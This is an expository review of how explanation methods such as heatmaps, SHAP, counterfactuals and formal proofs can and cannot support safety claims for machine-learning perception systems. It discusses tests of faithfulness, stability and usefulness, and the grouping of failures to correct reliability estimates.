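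The third claim concerns robustness. For a 78-year-old woman, the network's output was 0.93, and anything above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. A search produced three counterfactuals that reversed the prediction, and the smallest changes involved five of the 25 inputs. All three included a successful breathing trial, lower pressure from the ventilator and a different ventilator mode, which makes clinical sense. Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five inputs have to change, but the search shows only that five are enough, because it could have missed a change to fewer inputs. Failing to find a tiny change that reverses the output therefore doesn't prove robustness, although finding one would disprove it.

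Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient can't establish robustness, and mark that part of the argument as unfinished. They also leave the claims about data quality and technical validation undeveloped. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety, and that clinical trials will often also be necessary. A November 2026 review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, likewise treats explanations in clinical safety cases as one form of evidence alongside monitoring and human review.

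The approach is harder to apply to camera images. The ventilator network's inputs are named measurements, so a doctor can compare their ranking with a checklist, but there is no such checklist for pixels. Jia and colleagues suggest concept-based methods for images, because a highlighted area may not match any concept a person would recognise.

### Proving that a stop sign won't become a speed limit

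A formal method can supply the proof that a search for counterfactuals can't. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, present a method called ViTaX, which concentrates on a single dangerous confusion. The user supplies an image of class y, such as a stop sign, a dangerous alternative t, such as a 60 km/h sign, and the largest permitted change ε to any pixel value. ViTaX then works as follows:

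1. It ranks the pixel values by how strongly the score for t responds to each of them.
2. It takes the top half of the ranking, lets these values vary by up to ε in any combination, and holds the rest of the image fixed.
3. A verification tool calculates l, the lowest possible score for y, and u, the highest possible score for t. If l > u, the network can't prefer t to y.
4. If the proof succeeds, ViTaX tries a larger set, and otherwise a smaller one, until it finds the largest set for which the proof works.

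In an invented example, 30 values are free to vary, and the score for "stop" stays above 0.62 while the score for "60" stays below 0.55, so the proof succeeds. Adding a 31st value lowers the bound for "stop" to 0.58 and raises the bound for "60" to 0.60, so the proof fails. Wang and colleagues call the successful result a semifactual, meaning that even if those 30 values change, the sign isn't classified as a 60 sign.

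Freeing more values can only widen the range of possible scores, so the search can halve the remaining options at each step, and an image with 784 pixels needs about ten runs of the verification tool. In tests on German traffic signs, ViTaX averaged 47 seconds per image, while VeriX, an earlier formal method that considers all alternative classes at once, took 26 minutes.

The average set for the traffic signs contained only about 31 values. A large set is better for a safety claim, although Wang and colleagues treat a small one as a good result because it makes the explanation more focused. They note that a robust network produces a large set, since many values can change together without causing the confusion. A less precise verification tool reduced the set for a small digit classifier from 130 values to 111, probably because the tool could prove less. A reviewer who rewarded small sets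 would therefore favour fragile networks and weak tools. Sun glare can change almost every pixel at once, so a proof that covers only 31 of them gives very little assurance about glare.

The list of dangerous confusions should also come from the hazard analysis. Wang and colleagues assign a low risk to misreading a stop sign as "no passing", and the proof that rules out "60" doesn't cover this error, but a car that makes it won't stop either. If the hazard is a car that drives through a junction without stopping, every misreading of the stop sign contributes to it, and the proof has to cover them all.

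For deeper networks, ViTaX relies on a verification tool called CP-Star, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which draws random altered copies of an image and calculates bounds that should contain the output for most further copies. If the bounds enclose the results for every sampled copy, the zero-failure rule applies. Covering 99.9% of copies with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples. The remaining 0.1% may include the dangerous copies, which an attacker would look for.

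Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee applies to one image, that choosing ε takes expertise and that user studies are still needed. To support a claim about stop signs in general, a team would have to run the method on a representative sample of signs and report how often the proof succeeds. That success rate is a statistical estimate and, like any other, depends on the operational profile.

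### Which explanations fit the standards

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation is the right kind of evidence before asking whether it is correct. The team, all NVIDIA employees, derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault. The criteria cover seven stages, from hazard identification to incident investigation.

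ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which causes an AI error that can spread through the system. It requires the safety analysis to identify these elements. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore propose that an explanation used for hazard identification must contain a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A SHAP ranking doesn't meet this criterion, however accurate it is, because it contains no directed causal paths. They call this mismatch the evidence-type gap. Their other criteria for hazard identification are a quantified effect, control for confounding (as in the rain and night example) and a list of triggering conditions.

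They scored six methods on each criterion, giving 2 points if the method's type of output can satisfy the criterion, 1 if it can partly satisfy it and 0 if it can't.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
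| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The gap at a stage is the best causal method's score minus the best non-causal method's score, divided by the maximum score. For hazard identification, structural causal models score all 8 points and counterfactuals score 3, so the gap is 62.5%. The gap is 50% for both incident investigation and data management. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that these three stages require causal explanations because their gaps exceed a 30% threshold. At the other four stages, causal methods have no advantage.

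The result depends heavily on how they read the standards. They interpret "causal" in the strict sense of Judea Pearl's theory, which separates associations from the effects of interventions, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. The safety analysis must contain a causal chain, but an explanation method doesn't have to produce it. Dong and colleagues, for example, wrote such chains for their underwater vehicle from the HAZOP results. The rubric also omits concept-based methods, surrogates such as LIME, and formal proofs.

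The team illustrated the rubric with a driving model that plans a path and describes its reasoning in words. They took 1,996 recorded clips and added seven disturbances at various strengths: brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly blocked sensor. With the originals, this gave 79,840 cases. They then measured how far each disturbance moved the planned path.

SHAP did poorly, possibly in part because the statistical model it explained accounted for only 12% of the variation in how far the path moved. Among failures in which the driving model's written reasoning hadn't changed, SHAP placed the responsible disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of cases. In one approach to a stop signal, extra brightness moved the path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The written reasoning was no better as a warning. In the quarter of disturbed cases with the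 largest deviations, it changed only 48.4% of the time.

The causal model produced the right type of output, but its content was incomplete. In all ten repetitions, it connected brightness, darkness and noise to the path. At the chosen significance level of 0.01, it never included fog, rain, motion blur or the blocked sensor. A level of 0.05 added fog, but the other three were still missing at 0.10. An engineer who trusted this diagram would conclude that rain was harmless. An attempt to diagnose the disturbance from its later effects was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common answer.

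A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven disturbances. Priyadershi and colleagues added the disturbances themselves, to the same clips, so the comparison is a controlled experiment, although they describe it as a correlational screen. The average difference directly estimates the effect of do(rain), at least for artificial rain. This weakens the case for causal explanation methods in hazard identification, because testers can often create the condition they want to study. Such methods are more useful after an accident, when testers did not control the weather, or when engineers need to know the steps between the rain and the wrong path.

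Priyadershi and colleagues state most of the other limits. They scored the methods themselves, tested only three of the six, and used one driving model and one data set. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and commit to downgrading any verdict the raters dispute. They also stress that an explanation of an admissible type can still be wrong.

### Does assurance need explanations?

Many researchers and officials think explanations can support safety claims. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the use of explanations in self-driving and called them an essential tool for meeting safety requirements. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends that AI in vehicles remain explainable so that known risks don't resurface. It also warns that scenario-based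 tests are weaker for rare cases, and that manufacturers may tune their systems to scenarios they know in advance. According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 (*Safety of the intended functionality*) already recommends checking that a model's decisions depend on relevant data.

A common argument for this position comes from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. As *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises it, driving is too complex to test completely, so people need to understand the model's decisions to find out where it could go wrong. Explanations may be unnecessary where engineers have validated a system well enough in practice, as with collision avoidance in aircraft.

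The opposing view is that regulators should judge a model only by what it does. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), few people hold this view, and those who do argue that humans also explain their actions with stories they make up afterwards, and that the law punishes acts rather than thoughts. In the industry interviews in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), some participants wanted certification authorities to test models on hidden data sets, which would make it harder to tune a system to the test. Developers can write a safety argument without explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a pedestrian emergency braking system whose learned models don't explain their outputs.

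The comparison with humans isn't convincing, because behavioural evidence for a learned component has to cover far more conditions than a driving test does. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and can assume that someone who sees pedestrians in ordinary clothes will also see them in reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey's results suggest that nobody can assume this about a car.

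But the argument from incomplete testing is also weaker than it seems. A heatmap explains the output for an existing image, so it misses the same cases as the test set. It can help only if it reveals that the output depends on something that also matters for other images.

Suppose a detector recognises people only when they are on a crossing. On a street where one person in 10,000 crosses elsewhere, it misses 1 person in 10,000. This is within a limit of 1 in 2,000, so it should pass. A test with 6,000 people on that street has a 55% chance of including nobody away from a crossing. On a street where one person in ten crosses elsewhere, the same detector misses 10% of people. The first test gives no warning of this, because all or nearly all of its results are correct detections. Heatmaps of those detections could give a warning if they highlighted the crossing instead of the person.

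The testers would then photograph people away from crossings, and the safety claim would rest on those new results. A team that thought of crossings without a heatmap could run the same tests. So explanations aren't necessary for assurance, but they can help when the operational profile may change in ways the team hasn't foreseen. The experts in Fresz and colleagues' study similarly considered explanations helpful for finding biases and failures during development, but expected them to have little effect on certification, which relies on complete and correct information.

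The requirement that an explanation be correct is harder to meet. In 2021, the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* noted that explanations could give an authority confidence in a system, but that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. If the heatmaps had wrongly highlighted the people, the team would have had more confidence in the detector and no reason to look beyond the crossings.

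## Testing whether explanations are correct and stable

Explanations should be tested for faithfulness, stability and usefulness to engineers. A heatmap is unfaithful if it highlights the people when the detector relies on the crossing. It is unstable if a little noise in the image changes it completely. Even a faithful, stable heatmap may not help an engineer judge the detector correctly.

An explanation can look plausible and be stable without being correct. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the heatmaps of some explanation methods look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the contours in an image. These contours often coincide with what a person would consider important, and faint noise would probably change them little. But an edge detector never uses the network, so its output can't explain anything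 about the network.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues propose two tests. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the heatmap each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't depend on that learning. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

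Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It averages the gradient along a line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. After randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original heatmap. The outline comes from the multiplication step, so someone looking only at the heatmap could mistake it for a real explanation.

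A method can pass because its heatmaps respond to the weights and still give wrong explanations. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test in which images contained several objects and only one determined the label. If an image contains only one object, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so randomizing the weights may barely change the heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to object detectors. A team testing explanations of a pedestrian detector should use street scenes that contain plenty of other things to highlight.

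### Deleting and inserting parts of the image

The deletion test removes parts of an image, starting with those the heatmap scores highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If a detector relies on the torso, removing the torso first should make its confidence fall sharply. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first. A faithful heatmap should give a low average confidence during deletion and a high one during insertion.

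The result depends on what replaces the removed parts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four replacements on a network that classifies breast MRIs, using 116 test scans. The table gives the average confidence during deletion for some of the methods.

| Order of removal | Black patches | Darkest value in the scan | White patches | Attention masking |
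|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM does barely better than a random order and HiResCAM does slightly worse. The network chooses between three classes, so guessing would give a confidence of about one third. The patches were darker than anything in the test scans and seem to have pushed the network close to guessing wherever they were placed. Attention masking, which completely excludes a patch from the network's computation, separates the methods much better but works only for transformers.

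The network was right on only 57% of the scans. Poolpol and colleagues reasonably argue that an explanation should describe a poor model as faithfully as a good one. However, the ranking of methods might differ for a better model.

Another way to test an explanation is to delete the parts it scores highly from the training images and retrain the network, so that the network is used to the gaps. Hooker and colleagues did this, and Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings. However, this tests the retrained network rather than the one in the car.

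Several recent variants of Integrated Gradients use image generators to build elaborate paths from the baseline to the input, and their developers report large improvements. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, found that results depended on the baseline rather than the path. A method using straight lines from several random-noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. DiffIG, one of the generator-based variants, had been steered by a reward trained on the same metric that its developers used to evaluate it.

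With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline. A heatmap of a person in black clothing at night would therefore leave out most of the clothing, even if the detector relied on it.

Results for one network also don't carry over well to another. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on eight image networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026). They checked how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the box around the object, which a random point does 61% of the time. Grad-CAM scored 98% on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a newer transformer. The rankings of methods on pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A common measure of faithfulness, run with nearly default settings, couldn't distinguish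 the methods.

The box test measures location rather than faithfulness. If a detector relies on the crossing, a faithful heatmap should miss the person.

### Planting a cue

None of these tests compares the heatmap with a known correct answer. Experimenters can create one by training a network to depend on a cue they choose. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs.

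To confirm that a network had learned a cue, the researchers added that cue to images of other classes. They counted the network as faulty if its prediction switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if its prediction switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

When the X-rays of hands contained the tag, the faulty network's heatmaps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But the heatmaps of the sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. TCAV, the concept-based method, gave fewer false alarms, but someone has to name the concept first.

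No method reliably revealed the blurred background. This is worrying for driving, where cues such as haze and glare also spread over much of the image.

A cue that nobody suspects and that is absent from the images under review is even harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on images without the cue, and concluded that none of the methods could conclusively reveal the fault. For the tag in the X-rays of hands, the heatmaps did differ, since three of the four attribution methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale. But an engineer who has only the faulty network can't make this comparison, and the heatmaps of two sound networks might differ just as much.

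*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. The less optimistic study still gives useful advice for confirming a suspected cue, which is to compute the heatmap for images that contain the cue and for the output class that the cue would favour.

Real cues are also less consistent than a tag on every image of a class. For example, many pedestrians stand on crossings, but not all. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) plants cues of varying strength, which match the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with 10% by chance. A team could use the same design to find the weakest dependence on a cue that its explanation method still reveals.

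### What attribution scores can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that there is a mathematical limit to what can be learned from the scores of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of the features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

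Suppose a detector's confidence depends only on the brightness of a pedestrian's reflective strips. It is 0.2 for black strips, the baseline, and 0.6 for the strips in the image, so completeness requires a score of 0.4, the difference. In one such detector, confidence rises steadily with brightness. In another, it peaks at 0.8 for duller strips and is still falling at the brightness in the image. Both get the same score, although brighter strips would raise the first detector's confidence and lower the second's.

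The theorem generalises this. Suppose an engineer uses a feature's score to decide whether the model responds to small changes in that feature. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when it does, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it doesn't, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves 1. The result holds only for model classes flexible enough to include such counterexamples, and neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

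Because a worst case over all possible networks could be rare among trained ones, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature, so they are weaker evidence about whether a heatmap picks out the right region, such as a torso, which covers many pixels.

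The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, or to plain gradients when the change in the input is small enough. It also leaves a more direct approach untouched, which is to change the feature and run the model again. With *n* random changes, the probability of noticing that the model responds is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change to the feature, ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of 92%. Ten features that vary independently take about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. An engineer who already suspects the strips can darken all their pixels together, which turns many features into one.

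*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for correlated features, and the Lean proof checker has verified it. If two features usually occur together, equally accurate models can rely on either one. A ranking of the features by importance that stays the same across these models must be wrong about some of them. This matters more for a detector that engineers retrain every few weeks than for a fixed one, because an explanation of the old version may not describe the new one.

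### SAFARI: how far and how often explanations change

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, apply reliability methods to the explanations themselves. Several of them also worked on Dong and colleagues' method for estimating failure probabilities. They consider all images within a small distance of an original image and compare heatmaps by their correlation, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. A correlation below 0.4 counts as a different explanation and one above 0.6 as the same explanation. They look for two types of failure:

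- **Changed heatmap:** the prediction stays the same, but the explanation is different.
- **Hidden error:** the prediction becomes wrong, but the explanation stays the same.

A changed heatmap can mislead an engineer who draws conclusions from a single image. A reviewer who checks heatmaps for signs of trouble can also miss a misread stop sign when its heatmap looks the same as that of a correctly read one.

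To find the worst case, the team uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. For changed heatmaps, it works as follows:

1. Create 1,000 randomly altered copies of the image.
2. Give each copy a fitness of 1 divided by the correlation between its heatmap and the original one. If the prediction has changed, make the fitness negative.
3. Select parents, favouring fitter copies. Pairs of parents swap half of their pixel values, and a few values change at random.
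4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 500 rounds and keep the best copy.

The algorithm searches for hidden errors in two phases because misclassified copies are rare. It first favours copies that are close to being misclassified. Once more than half of the copies are misclassified, it favours those whose heatmaps resemble the original heatmap.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, this search found a change in the heatmap 72 times as large, by mean squared error, as random sampling found with the same number of samples. This result is only a lower limit on the worst case, because a larger change may exist.

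The second measure is the probability that a randomly altered copy produces a failure. Subset simulation estimates it in stages, much like the adaptive multilevel splitting that Dong and colleagues use for rare misclassifications. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly strict conditions and the last one is the failure itself, then

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

For changed heatmaps, each stage lowers the maximum permitted correlation so that about a tenth of the copies qualify. For hidden errors, the early stages move towards a misclassification, and the later stages raise the correlation.

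Huang and colleagues report that estimating a probability of about 5 in a million took 15,000 samples, compared with 11.3 million for simple sampling. But the 15,000 seems to leave out the 250 random moves that each sample makes at every later stage. Including them gives about 3 million evaluations, so the method reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of about four instead of 750. The reduction is much larger for a hidden error with a probability of about 2 in 100 billion, which takes roughly 6 million evaluations instead of 1.3 trillion.

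The ranking of explanation methods depends on the network and the type of failure. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were the most resistant to heatmap changes. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients had the lowest probability of a changed heatmap on all four networks compared. The ranking differed for a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These results are averaged over 20 images, with the probabilities averaged on a logarithmic scale.

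| Method | Changed heatmap: lowest correlation found | Changed heatmap: probability | Hidden error: highest correlation found | Hidden error: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.46 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.94 | 10⁻³³ |
| FullGrad | 0.32 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 0.80 | 10⁻³³ |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

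Random noise would almost never change a Grad-CAM heatmap here, but the genetic search changed the heatmaps of every method. The relevant measure depends on whether the team is worried about random noise or an attacker. Neither measure covers larger changes such as rain or glare.

LIME was far less stable. On handwritten digits, about 69% of randomly altered copies got a different explanation. LIME first divides an image into segments, and the alterations changed those segments. With the segments fixed, the probability of a different explanation fell to about 10⁻¹⁵. Huang and colleagues attribute instability to the shape of the network's output function rather than the explanation methods, but in this case LIME itself was clearly responsible.

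An unstable heatmap may still be correct, in which case the instability is in the detector. If faint noise makes a detector rely on the crossing instead of a person's outline, a faithful heatmap has to change too. A faithful heatmap may also fail to reveal an error, because a network can look at the right sign and still misread it.

A team that insists on stable explanations can end up with a less accurate network or less informative explanations. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced the probability of a changed heatmap from about 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁴³, but it also reduced the network's accuracy from 88% to 70%. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, the most stable method on one transformer was attention rollout, whose heatmaps were nearly flat.

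### Whether people find the fault

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people would notice their planted cues. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been told about possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

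| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who hadn't been told about possible cues didn't reject the faulty model with any explanation method, although explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected it, and participants who saw no explanations even preferred it. The differences are small, and medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure, so I wouldn't read much into a difference of one point.

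A misleading explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 1,150 online participants tried to predict a classifier's decisions after a training phase. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with none. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

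These results don't show how well a safety assessor would do with a pedestrian detector. Assessors have more time and expertise than online participants, but they usually don't know which cue to look for either.

### Before a safety argument cites a heatmap

Suppose a safety argument cites heatmaps as evidence that a detector relies on people and not on crossings. The developers should first show that:

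- the heatmaps change when they randomise the weights of this particular network;
- the method reveals planted cues, including weak ones, in copies of the detector trained to depend on them, and rarely gives false alarms for sound copies;
- the heatmaps stay similar under realistic changes, such as rain, as long as the detector still relies on the same things;
- the people who review the heatmaps can tell faulty copies from sound ones without knowing the cue.

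I don't know of a published safety argument that meets all four conditions. Even an argument that met them would support claims only about the images the reviewers had examined and the kinds of cues the developers had planted.

An explanation doesn't have to be this good to be useful when engineers are looking for faults, because they can check what a heatmap suggests. If it highlights the crossing, they can edit the crossing out of the image or photograph people elsewhere, and a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. But if the heatmaps look fine, engineers have nothing specific to check.

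For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a detector depends on crossings. The explanation method reveals this dependence in 60% of the detectors that have it and gives a false alarm for 20% of those that don't. An alarm raises the probability of a dependence to 25%, which justifies a day of testing. Without an alarm, the probability falls only to about 5%. A thousand more heatmaps may not reduce it further, because a method that misses the dependence in one image may miss it in all of them.

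## Using explanations to find failures and correct reliability estimates

Engineers looking for faults usually start with the test images that the network got wrong. There can be thousands, and separate heatmaps don't show what the images have in common. Failure grouping sorts the images into groups whose errors seem to share a cause. Once engineers have named a cause, such as low sun, testers can measure how often the network fails in low sun and recalculate its failure probability for roads where low sun is more common.

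### Grouping failures by heatmap

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed a grouping method called HUDD with the car-sensor maker IEE. It works as follows:

1. For every misclassified test image, HUDD calculates how relevant each neuron was to the output. It starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, using Rᵢ = Σₗ (zᵢₗ / Σⱼ zⱼₗ) · Rₗ. Here Rₗ is the relevance of neuron l, and zᵢₗ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron l in the next layer.
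2. Within each layer, it compares the resulting heatmaps of every pair of images and merges the most similar images into clusters.
3. It keeps the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.
4. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and name what they have in common.

One of the networks determined where a driver was looking. HUDD sorted the network's 5,371 failures into 16 clusters, so an engineer who checks five images per cluster looks at only 80. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two classes. Another cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no output class, so retraining alone can't fix those failures.

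HUDD also selects images for retraining from a pool of new images, picking those whose heatmaps are closest to a cluster. Engineers then label the selected images. The table compares test accuracy after retraining with the better of two alternatives that used the same number of randomly chosen, labelled images.

| Task | Before retraining | Images chosen by cluster | Images chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
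| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

For five of the six networks, most of the gain came from having more images. The clusters added between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points. The retraining doesn't use the names engineers give the clusters, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the engineers named the causes correctly.

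A later method, SEDE, replaces the engineer's description with a rule. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) used a genetic search to vary the settings of a face simulator until its images fell into a given cluster. Further searches produced images that the network got wrong and very similar ones that it got right. A rule-learning program then compared the settings of the two sets. A typical rule might be that the network fails when the driver's head is turned more than 60 degrees and the angle of the light is above 45 degrees.

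SEDE produced 26 sets of rules from 31 clusters. One head-pose network was right on 87% of random simulator images, but its accuracy on images that matched the rules ranged from 6% to 80% across clusters. The comparison with successful images matters because HUDD's clusters contain only failures. Finding a parked car in 70% of a detector's failures means little if 70% of its successes show one too.

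Engineers can also use a rule to decide what to look up in operational data, in this case how often drivers turn their heads that far in such light.

### Describing the groups in words

Newer methods use language and vision models to describe groups of images on which a network fails, so they don't need a simulator. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. "Slice-then-tag" methods cluster the failures, and then a person or a captioning model describes each cluster. "Tag-then-slice" methods label images with attributes, such as "night" or "wet road", and then group them by attribute. If the labels also cover the images that the network got right, the team can calculate a failure rate for each group.

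Object detectors must be analyzed at a finer level than the whole image, because a detector can find one person in an image and miss another. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model helps propose possible causes of failures, a vision-language model links them to regions of the image, and a statistical check follows.

A fluent description can still be unhelpful. *VISLIX* (2025) notes that summaries based on captions are often too general and miss subtler errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that the models writing the descriptions have no connection to the internal logic of the network under test. It instead forms the groups from named concepts that the network computes before its output, so the method only works on networks designed to compute such concepts.

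### From a cause to a corrected estimate

Suppose failure grouping reveals that a detector has trouble with backlit scenes, where the sun is behind the person. It fails on 20% of these scenes and on 0.5% of all others. The overall failure rate depends on how common backlit scenes are:

- In the test set, 2% of scenes are backlit, so the rate is 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.005, or about 0.9%.
- In operation, 10% of scenes are backlit, so the rate is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.005, or about 2.5%.

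Backlit scenes cause 45% of the failures in the test set but 82% of those in operation. With 10,000 test images, the 95% interval for the failure rate is already narrow, at 0.7% to 1.1%, but it doesn't apply to the roads where the system operates. A larger test with the same mix of scenes would not correct this.

The corrected estimate is less precise, with an interval of about 1.9% to 3.0%, because only 200 of the 10,000 test images are backlit. Knowing the cause also helps the team choose its next images. If about 3,900 of 10,000 new test images were backlit, the margin of error would shrink from about 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points.

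CUBICS applies the same kind of weighting to situations listed in advance. Failure grouping can add situations that weren't on the list.

The correction can go wrong if the team misidentifies the cause. Suppose the failures come from sun reflecting off wet roads, so that the detector fails on 40% of backlit wet scenes and on no backlit dry ones. If half of the backlit test scenes were wet, the team would still measure a 20% failure rate on backlit scenes and blame the backlight. On roads where 90% of backlit scenes are wet, the overall failure rate would be about 4%, not 2.5%. This is a realistic risk, since Priyadershi and colleagues did no better than guessing when they tried to diagnose disturbances from their later effects. Testers can check whether backlight is the cause by collecting backlit scenes on dry roads and seeing whether the failures persist.

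### Causes that grouping misses

In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) tested how well grouping works by creating failures with known causes. They took images that six networks had handled correctly and added darkness, blur, noise, sunglasses or other changes until the networks failed. They compared 99 combinations of features and clustering algorithms, and counted a cause as found if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in a cluster.

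Heatmaps did poorly on causes of failure that affect the whole image, such as blur. Two blurred faces could end up in different clusters because one had a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes. The recommended combination found 97% of the causes, and it described the images using features from VGG16, a network trained on ordinary photographs for a different task. Its clusters therefore show which failing images look alike, which is enough to identify a dangerous condition, but they shouldn't count as evidence of how the tested network processed those images.

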